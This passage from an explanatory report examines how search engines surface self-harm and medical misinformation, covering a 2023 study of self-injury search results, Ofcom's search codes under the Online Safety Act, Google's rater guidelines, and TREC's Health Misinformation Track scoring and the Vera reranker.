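|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 25% | 17% | 12% | 79% |
| Suicide | 12% | 25% | 37% | 63% |
| Eating disorders | 29% | 22% | 18% | 65% |

The ambiguous category is largest for suicide partly because the coding rules put memorial pages, songs, dictionary definitions and material on assisted dying there. Overall, the first two coders agreed on 69% of the links. Jussim and colleagues therefore advise treating the percentages as approximate. That seems right, because the 22% depends on borderline decisions about what counts as glorifying.

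Comparing these figures with those from 2007 does not show whether search has become safer, because the 2007 queries were only about suicide and went only to web search, and Biddle's team classified pages by different rules. SafeSearch, the filter for explicit results, was off for the web searches, so the web figures do not describe what a child with the filter on would have seen.

Google had the highest share of links promoting self-injury, at 26%, and AOL the lowest, at 19%, but Google also returned the fewest links unrelated to self-injury. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows each engine's share with unrelated links excluded.

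| Engine | Unrelated links | Links promoting self-injury | Promoting, as a share of related links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22% | 26% | 34% |
| Yahoo | 32% | 23% | 34% |
| DuckDuckGo | 37% | 21% | 34% |
| Bing | 39% | 20% | 32% |
| AOL | 40% | 19% | 31% |

The difference between the engines nearly disappears. The fewer unrelated links an engine returned, the more harmful ones it returned, and this held across all five engines. With so few engines, the pattern could be partly chance, but it is what we would expect if they all drew on much the same pages and some matched the search terms better. For these queries, better matching alone brings up more pages of every kind on the subject, including dangerous ones. Google also had the largest share of prevention links, at 28% compared with 20% for each of the others.

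The share of links promoting self-injury also varied by type of search. It was 28% for images, 20% for web pages and 16% for videos. Images made up 39% of the sample but half of all the links promoting self-injury. In Google's web search, coders classed only 7% of the very first results as promoting self-injury, but another 43% as ambiguous.

### Coded words

The 30 terms included both ordinary phrases and coded words that online communities use to avoid filters. To illustrate the coded words, Jussim and colleagues imagine a society that frowns on dancing, where dancers might write "d@nse" to find each other and avoid a filter for "dance".

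Links promoting self-injury made up 22% of all the links returned, with 19 percentage points coming from coded words and 3 from ordinary ones. Jussim and colleagues conclude that a user is six times more likely to meet such content with a coded word, but that follows only if both kinds of term returned about the same number of links. If coded words had supplied two thirds of all the links, about 28% of their results would have promoted self-injury, against 9% for ordinary words. The gap would still be large, but the factor would be about three.

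There are two plausible explanations. Engines may recognise the ordinary phrases as sensitive but not the coded ones. Or the coded terms may be what researchers call a data void, a query for which hardly any reliable pages exist. Charities write pages in ordinary language. If the only people who write "d@nse" are those who promote it, keyword matching will return only their pages, and reordering them won't help.

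The second explanation counters part of Grohol's objection and supports another part. Ordinary questions about suicide, which he thought were bound to return bad results, did comparatively well in 2023. Coded words did badly, and for those searches the query does determine much of the result. But people who search for a coded word aren't always determined to find harm. A parent might look up a word from a child's phone to learn what it means, and would then see the community's own pages.

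### What the Online Safety Act asks of a search engine

In 2008 the law gave British search engines little reason to act, because suicide sites were not in themselves illegal. The Online Safety Act 2023 now requires search companies to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, including content that amounts to the crime of encouraging or assisting suicide. In its codes of practice, Ofcom recommends measures for meeting these duties. A company that adopts them counts as complying, but it may use other measures instead if it records what it has done and how that meets the duties.

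The search code has several versions. The first with legal force applied from 17 March 2025, and Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists it as superseded after 29 September 2026. It was probably superseded because of Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), which add a measure for detecting intimate images shared without consent. The draft of 25 June 2026 includes that measure and further changes that were not in force when Ofcom published it. Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) explains that the government made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence in December 2025, so Ofcom decided to treat suicide and self-harm as one kind of harm. The resulting change to the codes, which has to go through Parliament, extends existing measures to self-harm and adds no new ones.

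Four of the recommendations in the June draft bear on what a user in danger sees:

- **Removal or lower ranking.** When a company has reason to suspect that a result is illegal, it should review it. If the content is illegal, the company should either keep it out of UK results or give it a lower priority in the ranking. This applies to every search service, whatever its size.
- **Weighing the harm.** In deciding how far to lower a result, the company should consider how severe the harm could be, how much illegal content the address hosts, and users' interest in any lawful material there.
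- **Search suggestions.** Large general search services should let users report a suggested query that leads towards the most serious illegal content. If the wording presents a clear risk, the company should stop suggesting it to anyone in the UK.
- **Crisis information.** This is the helpline box described above. Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025), which summarises the first code, mentions only suicide queries for the general public. The June draft adds self-harm.

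The measure on suggestions addresses a problem visible in 2007, when search engines suggested some of the dangerous queries. But it relies on someone noticing and reporting a bad suggestion, which a person in crisis is unlikely to do.

The code on illegal content also excludes much of what the two studies counted. Ofcom notes that most content related to self-harm does not amount to the offence. A post that romanticises self-injury may well be lawful, as may a page that discusses methods without encouraging anyone. Such content can keep its ranking in adults' results, but the rules for children go further. Ofcom says that since July 2025, services that children are likely to use should also act on lawful content that promotes suicide or self-harm, for example by ranking it lower, and should exclude it from children's results through safe search settings.

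### Clause C1.5

Ofcom's requirements are limited even for illegal content. Under clause ICS C1.5 of the June draft, a search service that lowers a result need not place it below other results where that is "not possible", either because only illegal content is relevant to the query or because the query is so specific that illegal content is "reasonably considered to be most relevant". The code in force presumably contains the same clause, since neither of the 2026 amendments is about ranking.

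Suppose an engine demotes suspected illegal pages by halving their scores. For an ordinary query, an illegal page drops from 8 to 4 and ranks below a charity's page that scores 6. For a coded word, the illegal page also drops from 8 to 4, but it stays first because the best lawful page scores 1. The engine has lowered the illegal page's priority in both cases, so both results are acceptable under C1.5.

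This clause makes Grohol's argument part of regulatory guidance. The more precisely someone asks for illegal material, the less the engine has to change its ranking. The March 2023 data suggest that this exception is not rare, because searches using coded words produced most of the harmful results and are the most likely to meet the clause's conditions. How often they do is unknown, since the coders did not judge legality.

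The clause has some merit. If an engine had to lower a page when nothing else was relevant, it would have to fill the top of the list with pages the user did not ask for. A strict rule might also lead companies to lower lawful pages on the same subject, such as journalism or research, as a precaution.

"Not possible" is too strong. An engine can show an empty list or a page of support that matches the query poorly. It can also remove the illegal page, which the code permits in every case. The clause reflects Ofcom's choice to let relevance limit how far demotion has to go. Ofcom makes the opposite choice elsewhere in the same document for web addresses on expert lists of child sexual abuse material. It recommends that general search services make sure UK users do not encounter these addresses, however well they match the query.

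The clause is weaker than it looks because a query seeking practical information about methods should still bring up the crisis box, even if an illegal page stays first beneath it. A user who enters a specific query in plain words would at least see a helpline. If the query uses a coded word, the box appears only if the engine recognises it, so the ranking measure and the box can fail on the same query.

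The duties took effect two years after Jussim and colleagues collected their links, so their figures are a baseline and cannot show whether the rules have worked.

### How far the rules reach AI search

Ofcom describes a search service as one that includes a search engine, which lets users search more than one website or database. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which is covered. A chat assistant that searches the live web before replying also seems to fit the description. A model that answers only from its training is not a search service under this definition because it doesn't search anything, though other parts of the Act may apply to the product it belongs to.

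It is less clear which measures an AI search tool would have to consider. The basic measure, removal or lower ranking, applies to all search services. The helpline box and the reporting of suggestions apply only to large general search services. Ofcom defines a general search service as one that draws on an index of the web and uses algorithms "that rank based on relevance to a search request". An assistant that fetches results from another company's engine and rewrites them may or may not fit that definition. Even if it does, Ofcom recommends the box only if the assistant has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK.

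The measures are also written for ranked lists. In ordinary search, moving an illegal page from third place to eighth makes it less visible. If a generator receives only the top five documents, the same move removes the page from its input, so demotion can protect the user of an AI summary more than the user of a list. For a coded word, the summary may protect the user less. Where C1.5 lets an illegal page stay first, the generator receives that page along with whatever else the search finds, and the user reads a summary in which the source is harder to recognise. The code has no measure for giving one sentence of a generated answer a lower priority than another.

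In June 2026 Ofcom added research on AI chatbots to its official assessment of how suicide and self-harm content reaches people. It did not propose new measures for search services at the time, but said it expected to update its documents again as technology changed.

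## Google's rater guidelines and their two separate scores

Ofcom's codes deal mainly with illegal pages. Many pages that could hurt a reader are lawful, and a search company largely decides for itself how to treat those. Google publishes some of its criteria in its *General Guidelines* (2025), a 182-page handbook, dated 11 September 2025, for the people who evaluate its search results. These raters give two separate scores. Needs Met measures how well a result serves the query. Page Quality measures how good the page is regardless of the query, and the rating begins with a check for harm, which TREC's relevance judgments lack.

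### What the ratings are for

Raters work for outside companies that Google hires. In a blog post about the guidelines, Google said there were more than 10,000 raters and described a typical task, the side-by-side test. A rater sees two sets of results for one query, one from the current version of Search and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well the pages in each set serve the query.

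A rating does not change the ranking of the page it describes. Google says this is because people could never rate every page on the web. The ratings measure how well the ranking systems work and provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving them. Clicks would be cheaper than ratings, but Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to users' experience. The explanation about clicks comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case over Google Search.

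When Google updated the guidelines in November 2023, it repeated that ratings "don't directly influence ranking" (Google, 2023). Ratings could still have a large indirect influence. Suppose engineers test a change that moves the honey page with no warning about babies from first place to third. If raters score that page highly, the change looks like a mistake, but if they give it the lowest score, the change looks like an improvement and Google may adopt it for everyone.

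### Needs Met and Page Quality

Needs Met has five main grades, which Google defines roughly as follows.

| Needs Met rating | When a rater should give it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query has one specific target and this result is it |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
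| Fails to Meet | Useless to all or almost all users |

In the terms of the five honey pages, the Needs Met scale combines being on the subject, being useful and being correct. An informational page has to be accurate to earn Highly Meets, and a medical page has to reflect the scientific consensus unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view.

Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Raters should ignore the query when they assign it, so a result's Page Quality and Needs Met scores can differ widely. In one of Google's examples, a result for "how many octaves on a guitar" shows the number for a piano. Its Needs Met rating is Fails to Meet, but the page is a good one about pianos and deserves a Page Quality rating of up to High.

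### YMYL and E-E-A-T

Google sets its highest Page Quality standards for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where content could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Some topics qualify because they are dangerous in themselves, such as self-harm, and others because inaccurate content about them could do harm, such as the symptoms of a heart attack. Google treats YMYL as a spectrum. Advice on when to go to the emergency room is clearly YMYL, advice on how often to replace a toothbrush may be, and advice on how often to wash jeans almost certainly isn't.

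In doubtful cases, raters should ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, whether even minor inaccuracies could cause harm, and whether most people would be content to ask their friends. These tests give conflicting results for the honey question. Most people would happily ask a friend about honey and coughs, but a page that omits a one-line warning about babies could lead to a serious illness.

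Raters consider a page's E-E-A-T (experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust) to decide how far they can rely on it. Experience means the writer has dealt with the topic first-hand, expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source. Trust is the extent to which the page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable". It matters most, and the other three are evidence for it. Google points out that a financial scammer may have extensive experience and expertise in running scams, but the scam is still untrustworthy.

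What counts as good evidence depends on the page's purpose. Someone who has been pregnant can give valuable tips on sleeping with pillows in the last trimester, but Google wants information about which sleep medications are safe in pregnancy to come from experts.

### The Lowest rating

Before weighing E-E-A-T in detail, raters check whether the page has a harmful or deceptive purpose, and then whether it could cause harm in a way the guidelines describe. If either is true, the page gets the Lowest rating, however well made it is.

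Two of Google's categories cover most of the dangerous pages discussed so far. "Harmful to Self or Other Individuals" includes pages that promote suicide or anorexia, or that give detailed instructions for suicide. It also includes health advice that contradicts expert consensus and could cause serious harm or keep someone from a life-saving treatment. "Harmfully Misleading Information" includes pages claiming, for example, that lemons cure cancer, and these get the Lowest rating even if the source seems expert or official. The page that reads "Honey cures whooping cough, so skip the doctor" would get Lowest under either category.

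News, educational and other pages that inform people about harmful acts are usually exempt. The exemption protects journalism and prevention work, but it depends on a page's purpose, and the 2007 suicide searches showed that purpose is an imperfect guide to what a page contains.

Google also tells raters to count a page as harmful if there is a "reasonable possibility" that viewing it would harm the most vulnerable people. Taken literally, this rule gives the Lowest rating to the page that recommends a spoonful of honey with no warning about babies. It would also give that rating to any peanut recipe without an allergy warning, which Google almost certainly doesn't intend. Where Google mentions that some people are more vulnerable than others, it is discussing scams, dangerous stunts and disturbing images. Its examples of harmful health advice contradict the consensus, while everything on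 the honey page is true, so most raters would probably not rate that page Lowest.

### Symptoms of dehydration

Google works through one YMYL query, "symptoms of dehydration", on both scales. It compares two pages that are both on the subject.

| | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| Source | No evidence of medical expertise or authority | A highly authoritative medical website |
| Content | Untrustworthy, potentially misleading or harmful | Reliable and accurate |
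| Needs Met | Unhelpful, although the article is topical | Very helpful |
| Page Quality | Not trustworthy, on a topic that demands trust | Very trustworthy |

An assessor following TREC's rule could mark both pages relevant. Under Google's instructions, the first page gets low ratings on both scales because its poor quality also makes it unhelpful for the query.

A lack of authority can lower a page's Needs Met rating even when the page is accurate. For the query "allergy symptoms", Google rates a news article about falling leaves only Slightly Meets, although it lists some common symptoms. The article is too narrow, and since allergies may be a YMYL topic, a medical resource would be more helpful.

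### When a harmful page fits the query

The guidelines address the conflict between match and harm in a section on how the two scales relate. Google explains that a page can be of such low quality that it is unhelpful or even harmful. Such pages "should be rated FailsM because the Page Quality issues interfere with helpfulness" (FailsM means Fails to Meet). Google makes an exception for queries for a particular website, such as a company's name, because people may search for any site they like.

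This is similar to the instruction to give harmful pages a zero, which reversed the scores in the nDCG illustration. But on Needs Met alone, a page of dangerous advice gets the same score as a page about beekeeping. The Page Quality score distinguishes them, because a good page about beekeeping would not be rated Lowest.

A second passage makes the rule depend on what the user wants. Google wants raters to give harmful, misleading and untrustworthy pages Fails to Meet when the user plainly does not want such material. This covers a query such as "symptoms of dehydration", but not queries where the user's intention is unclear. For those, the introduction to the guidelines sets the opposite default, so harmful results are appropriate only if the query's wording makes it clear that the user wants them and no other reasonable interpretation exists.

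The difference matters when someone searches for suicide methods and the result is a page of instructions. The Page Quality rating is Lowest whatever the query. For Needs Met, the rule on extremely low quality supports a rating of Fails to Meet, but a rater who decides that the user clearly wants instructions could use the other two passages to justify a higher one. As with Ofcom's clause C1.5, an explicit request for harmful material weakens the case for demoting it. Under Google's stricter wording, though, a query that might equally come from a nurse or a frightened parent does not count as an explicit request.

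### How the guidelines changed

In December 2016, the press reported that Google's top result for a question asking whether the Holocaust happened was a page that denied it. The page matched the query well, perhaps because historians seldom write pages that ask whether it happened. On the January 2025 call, Nayak mentioned a Holocaust denier's page as a past problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Google changed its systems so that reliable results appear first, but the notes contain no details of how it did so.

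Google also changed its instructions to raters in 2017, adding more detailed examples of low-quality pages, including hoaxes, misleading information and "unexpected offensive results", according to its blog post. The post doesn't mention the Holocaust, so the connection is an inference from the timing and the kind of examples.

The May edition of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) already contains the main harm rules. It assigns the Lowest rating to pages that encourage harm to oneself or others and to YMYL content that contradicts expert consensus. It also has a section on flagging "Upsetting-Offensive" results. It uses the acronym E-A-T rather than E-E-A-T because Google didn't add "experience" until December 2022.

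The definition of YMYL changed more. In 2019 it listed types of page that could affect the happiness, health, finances or safety "of users". Read strictly, that leaves out the coughing baby, because the user is the parent. In July 2022 Google refocused the definition on topics that need accuracy to prevent significant harm, according to the change log quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). By March 2024, Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) also covered "other people who are affected by the person who viewed the content", which includes the baby.

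The September 2025 edition added examples of AI Overviews. Haynes (2025), a search consultant, found three, one rated Slightly Meets and two rated Fails to Meet. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that they resemble the existing examples for other answers that Google displays above its results. None of the three seems to concern health, since the health queries in the Slightly Meets and Fails to Meet sections all come with ordinary web pages. In Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), a Google spokesperson called the edition a minor update with "no change to our rating guidance".

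The unchanged guidance creates a problem for generated text. When a result displays an answer directly, Google tells raters to base Needs Met largely on that answer, but to base any Page Quality rating on the page it links to. If raters treat AI Overviews the same way, the generated text gets no Page Quality rating and so skips the first step on that scale, which is screening for harm. A harmful overview should still get Fails to Meet if the rater recognises the harm. Google also warns that a short answer to some YMYL queries could mislead, which is a particular risk for a summary of a few dozen words.

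The blog post *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (TheGuideX, 2026) still treats the 182-page edition of September 2025 as current. Google usually revises the document about once a year, so a newer edition may have appeared since.

### From ratings to rankings

The antitrust case revealed that ratings can affect rankings in a second way, besides the tests of proposed changes. Google trains a ranking model called RankEmbed BERT on 70 days of search logs and raters' scores, according to Search Engine Roundtable's (2025) report on the court's September 2025 ruling. A rating still doesn't change the ranking of the page it describes, but it can help train a model that scores other pages.

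According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, RankEmbed compares embeddings, much like Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. It is fast and works well for common queries, but it can do badly on rare ones, which probably include the coded words in the self-harm searches. The notes cite Google's FastSearch product as a demonstration of RankEmbed's quality and report that Google uses FastSearch for retrieval-augmented generation in its Gemini app. Raters' opinions of web pages may therefore influence which documents a chat assistant receives, although this is an inference from the notes.

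Google also measures a document's quality automatically, with a score called Q*. It combines Q* with many other signals, including how well the document matches the query, into a single score that sets the order of the results. As with the weight c in the earlier scoring rule, the order depends on how much quality counts in that single score. If quality counts for too little, a dangerous page that closely matches the query can still rank first.

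The weights are not public, and Google has redacted parts of the notes. It is also not public whether RankEmbed learns from Needs Met, Page Quality or both. According to PPC Land, the court ordered Google to share data that includes raters' scores with qualified competitors, but that would not let the public check the scores. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) cautions that statements in the ruling may not describe how Search works today.

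### Authority, vulnerable readers and outcomes

Even if every rating affected the ranking, it would reflect only what a rater can judge from a page. Raters are ordinary web users, and Google asks them to research doubtful claims "to the extent the task time allows". They can return a task that needs knowledge they lack. For a medical page, they will often have to rely on who published it and what others say about that publisher. This is a sensible way to catch miracle cures and probably helps the average user more than a score based only on how well the page matches the query, but it uses the publisher's authority as a stand-in for the page's safety.

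The substitution fails when a good source is written for a different reader. An authoritative page on dehydration might list only the signs in adults. The parent of a sick baby could read it and feel reassured, because it leaves out infant signs such as fewer wet nappies and a sunken soft spot on the head. Both ratings would probably stay high. If the query had mentioned a baby, a rater could have given the page Fails to Meet for missing a key aspect of the question, but a rater who sees only "symptoms of dehydration" has no reason to.

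The two scales also treat small groups of users differently. Needs Met depends on what most people who type the query would want, so a page that helps 95 of 100 users and endangers the other five can still earn Highly Meets. The harm rule under Page Quality gives priority to the most vulnerable readers, but raters apply it without looking at the query, which is often the best clue to who those readers are. No rating combines the two to estimate how likely the page is to hurt someone who types that query.

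Raters in a side-by-side test record how helpful a page looks, but never learn whether a reader followed its advice or became ill. If they consistently overlook one kind of danger, the tests will favour rankings that don't account for it, and Google will have to learn of the problem from another source, as it did with the Holocaust results.

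## The TREC health track that scored harmful documents separately

Google's raters never learn what readers decide after reading a page. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) measured such decisions in a laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People’s Decisions*. Two of the researchers, Mark Smucker and Charles Clarke, later helped run a TREC track (a task that TREC repeats over several years) that treated wrong medical advice as worse than useless.

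### Ten treatments and sixty students

Sixty students each judged whether ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes, were helpful, unhelpful, or backed by inconclusive evidence. The correct answers, five helpful and five unhelpful, came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment.

For two of the ten treatments, the students answered without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results and could open as many as they liked but not run their own searches. Half of these pages had eight correct results and two incorrect ones, and the other half had the reverse. The researchers also put the first correct result in either first or third place.

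| Results shown | Place of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | third | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect | first | 23% | 35% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | third | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct | first | 70% | 6% |

A decision counted as harmful only if it was the opposite of the truth, so a student who wrongly answered "inconclusive" made an incorrect decision but not a harmful one. Students who saw mostly incorrect results did worse than students who saw no search results, even though one of the top three results was always correct. Those who said they knew the treatment well made 34% of their decisions correctly, compared with 20% for the rest, but this was still below the 43% for students who saw no results. The difference between the two kinds of results page is far too large to be due to chance, though the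 effect of the first correct result's position could be.

The experiment's mostly incorrect pages, with eight wrong results out of ten, are more realistic for treatments that do not help than for those that do. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier work in which 81% of a major search engine's top ten results reported that the treatment in the query helps. At that rate, a search would return mostly incorrect results for a useless treatment and mostly correct results for one that works. The researchers also had trouble finding eight pages against some of the treatments, and used pages about side effects to fill the gap. By the study's counts, mostly incorrect results reduced accuracy more for the five treatments that do not help, from 38% to 10%, than for the five that do, from 48% to 37%. None of the 24 students who saw mostly incorrect results about cinnamon and diabetes got the answer right.

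Using the same data, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) found in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* that the last page a student opened predicted the decision better than the first. When results were mostly incorrect, students were right 41% of the time if the last page they opened was correct, and 18% if it was not. For the first page, the figures were 29% and 21%. The last page may not have caused the decision, since people may stop searching when they find a page they agree with. In 22 cases, students shown mostly incorrect results opened none of them, and 55% of those decisions were harmful. Titles and short extracts may be enough to mislead people, though the sample is small.

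Pogacar and colleagues concluded that a page that leads the reader to a false belief can undo the benefit of the other pages. They suggested giving such a page a negative gain instead of the zero that a useless page gets.

### What the assessors recorded

The track ran from 2019 to 2022, first as the Decision Track and then as the Health Misinformation Track. In 2021, the organisers wrote 50 topics, each with a question ("Should I apply ice to a burn?"), a short query ("put ice on a burn") and an answer they had chosen themselves ("no"). Research teams searched more than a billion English web pages from April 2019 and returned up to 1,000 documents per topic. TREC calls one system's set of ranked lists a run.

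In its guidelines for that year, TREC (2021) asked assessors to record up to three things about each document:

- **Usefulness**, from 0 to 2, is how much the document would help someone who wants to decide about the treatment.
- **Supportiveness** is whether the document would encourage the reader to use the treatment, discourage it, or do neither.
- **Credibility**, from 0 to 2, is how far the assessor trusts the source. The instructions draw on Google's rater guidelines.

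A document full of false claims could get the highest usefulness score. TREC designed the scoring this way because misinformation causes harm when people mistake it for useful information. Assessors skipped the other two judgments for useless documents, assuming that readers would ignore those documents.

The organisers worked out afterwards whether each document was correct by comparing its supportiveness with their own answer, so assessors did not have to judge correctness or know that answer. A useful document counts as harmful if it promotes an unhelpful treatment or discourages a helpful one. This definition includes some pages that would injure nobody, such as one recommending a harmless but ineffective herb. It also misses some dangerous pages, such as one recommending an effective drug at the wrong dose.

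Under new rules in 2022, assessors recorded whether each useful document answered the question with yes, no or neither, and credibility became part of usefulness. A document was "very useful" if it deserved a place in the top ten results of a web search. In a second round, the organisers told the assessors the correct answer and had them compare correct documents in pairs to find the best ten. Halfway through, TREC (2022) reminded assessors that credibility is not correctness, since a well-written document with many references might still give harmful advice, such as injecting bleach.

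Judging documents this way took so long that NIST's assessors finished only 35 of the 50 topics in 2021, even though the organisers had cut the pool to the top 20 documents from each run. In 2022 they finished 45 of 50. Voorhees's argument that simple judgments keep test collections affordable applies here.

### Compatibility with two ideal lists

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, considered scoring the runs with nDCG but decided against it. nDCG needs a gain for every document, and they knew only which documents they preferred to others, not how many good documents it would take to offset a bad one.

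The track's order of preference starts with very useful, correct documents that have excellent credibility. Correct documents with less credibility come next, followed by neutral ones, then useless ones and finally incorrect ones. Among the incorrect documents, those with excellent credibility come last because readers are most likely to believe them. Credibility therefore raises a correct document's rank but lowers an incorrect one's, whereas a ranking function that simply added points for a trusted source would raise both.

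The organisers then scored each run with a measure called compatibility, which is the similarity between a run's ranking and an ideal one. It works as follows for a single topic:

1. Make an ideal helpful list from all the documents preferred to useless ones, with the best first.
2. Compare the run with this list at every depth. Take the top document of each, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and note what share of the documents the two have in common.
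3. Average these shares, with less weight on the deeper ones, so that agreement near the top counts most. This average is known as rank-biased overlap.
4. Divide by the score that the ideal list gets when compared with itself, so that a perfect match scores 1.
5. Do the same with an ideal harmful list, which has the most harmful document first.

If several documents on an ideal list are equally good or equally bad, the measure puts them in whichever order most closely matches the run. A good run has high helpful compatibility and low harmful compatibility.

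Suppose four pages about ice and burns are all very useful by TREC's definition, but two correctly advise against ice and two recommend it. The table shows scores for three possible results pages, counting only the first four places and giving each depth 95% of the weight of the one before. Within the correct and incorrect groups, the pages appear in the same order as on the ideal list.

| Results in order | nDCG for usefulness | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility |
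|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, helpful, helpful, harmful | 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Helpful, helpful, harmful, harmful | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Helpful, helpful, useless, useless | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |

The first two pages get the same nDCG because the harmful results are as "useful" as the helpful ones. The third page is the safest and has the lowest nDCG. With two separate scores, a researcher can see the harm without first deciding how much it matters. Somebody still has to make that decision to rank two runs when one is both more helpful and more harmful than the other. In 2022, the organisers ranked runs by helpful compatibility minus harmful compatibility, which gives the two equal weight.

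### What ordinary ranking did

One 2021 run, watbm25, came from Gordon Cormack's group at Waterloo, which describes it in NIST's *Runs* (2021) as BM25 without relevance feedback. It was therefore a plain keyword search that did not use its initial results to adjust the query. Its ranking resembled the ideal harmful list more than the ideal helpful one, with a harmful compatibility of 0.125 and a helpful compatibility of 0.099.

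This does not mean that most of its results were harmful. According to NIST's *Results* (2021), its top ten contained an average of 2.7 useful, correct documents and 2.4 incorrect ones. The two compatibility scores are hard to compare because the helpful list has twelve levels of preference and the harmful list only three. More documents are therefore tied on the harmful list, and ties raise a run's score. Comparing different runs on the same list is safer.

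The result also varied among keyword searches. Of the five runs that applied plain BM25 to the whole collection in 2021, the three that used the short query matched the harmful list better than the helpful one, and the two that used the full question did the reverse. Perhaps "put ice on a burn" shares more words with pages that recommend ice than "Should I apply ice to a burn?" does. The pattern did not recur in 2022, when a BM25 run with short queries matched the helpful list better, so the choice of topics may have mattered more than the wording.

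Two runs from 2022 give a cleaner comparison because the same team made both and one builds on the other. The run bm25 is again a keyword search. The run hm22.mdt5 can be matched by its pair of scores to a system described in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024). That system reorders the 1,000 best documents from BM25 using two language models. monoT5 estimates how relevant each document is to the question, and duoT5 compares documents in pairs and estimates which is more relevant. The training data for monoT5 came from a collection of about 500,000 queries paired with relevant passages from Bing results. Neither model receives the correct answer to the medical question.

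| Measure | bm25 | hm22.mdt5 |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG for usefulness | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Helpful compatibility | 0.193 | 0.278 |
| Harmful compatibility | 0.149 | 0.189 |
| Correct, useful documents in the top ten | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Incorrect documents in the top ten | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The figures come from NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* for bm25 and its matching page for hm22.mdt5. Better relevance ranking made the results both more helpful and more harmful. The top ten had hardly any more incorrect documents, so most of the rise in harmful compatibility probably comes from incorrect documents moving up the list.

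*Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) gives averages for the 37 topics that had at least one harmful document. On those topics, helpful compatibility rose by 0.067 and harmful compatibility by 0.040. The new ranking is better if help and harm count equally, but worse if harm counts more than about 1.7 times as much as help. For questions about serious illness, many people would probably give harm more weight than that.

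Limiting the search to trusted sources helped somewhat. In 2021, another Waterloo team ran BM25 on a smaller collection of health pages selected for credibility. Compared with their BM25 run on the full collection, helpful compatibility rose from 0.129 to 0.178 and harmful compatibility fell from 0.145 to 0.123. But nDCG for usefulness dropped from 0.58 to 0.24, so a comparison based only on nDCG would have favored the less safe run. The drop seems to have occurred largely because the smaller collection left out many useful pages.

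### Vera

The team behind hm22.mdt5 had already built a system to rank harmful documents lower. *Vera* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2021) grew out of a concern that relevance models learn from mostly credible text, and so get little training in telling good advice from bad. The team found that such models might promote misinformation.

Vera is a language model that predicts a document's stance. It reads a question and a document and estimates the probability that the document's answer is "true" (t) or "false" (f). The team trained it on assessors' judgments from the 2019 track. Vera does not work out the correct answer to the medical question. In the 2020 and 2021 tracks, the organisers supplied that answer, and Vera's job was to find the documents that agreed with it. Pradeep and Lin give the formula for a document's final score:

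score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × agreement

Agreement is t − f if the correct answer is yes and f − t if it is no. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts.

Two invented pages about ice and burns illustrate the scoring, with λ at 0.5. The first recommends ice and has a relevance of 0.9, a t of 0.90 and an f of 0.05. The second warns against ice and has a relevance of 0.7, a t of 0.10 and an f of 0.80. On relevance alone, the first page ranks higher. Because the correct answer is no, its final score is 0.45 − 0.425 = 0.025, while the second page scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and ranks first.

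The team also rewrote each question as a statement of the correct answer, such as "Ice does not help a burn", so that the relevance model would favor pages that agree with it. Four of their 2021 runs, scored by NIST, show what each step added.

| System | Given the correct answer? | nDCG for usefulness | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility | Incorrect documents in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
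| BM25 | no | 0.60 | 0.147 | 0.123 | 2.7 |
| BM25, then a relevance model | no | 0.63 | 0.203 | 0.153 | 3.1 |
| The same, with the question rewritten | yes | 0.63 | 0.270 | 0.093 | 1.3 |
| The same, with Vera added (λ = 0.5) | yes | 0.60 | 0.302 | 0.038 | 0.6 |

BM25 and the Vera system have the same nDCG for usefulness to two decimal places, yet BM25's harmful compatibility is more than three times as high. Vera mostly swapped incorrect documents for correct ones that were about as useful. It also did better on both lists than a run in which people had searched for correct documents by hand, though Clarke and colleagues point out that those people had not tried to put the most credible documents first. In the 2020 track, Vera had beaten the second-best run by 19.2 points (68%) on the main measure.

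These gains depended on the answer key. A real search engine does not receive the correct answer along with each question.

### Who decides the correct answer?

The organisers anticipated this objection. For each topic, they linked to the source they had relied on, so anyone could check their choice. TREC also attached a disclaimer that nobody should base a medical decision on these answers, which were meant for testing search systems. The 2021 design also makes errors in the answers fairly easy to correct. Assessors recorded what each document recommends, not whether it is right, so changing an answer would only mean recalculating which documents are harmful.

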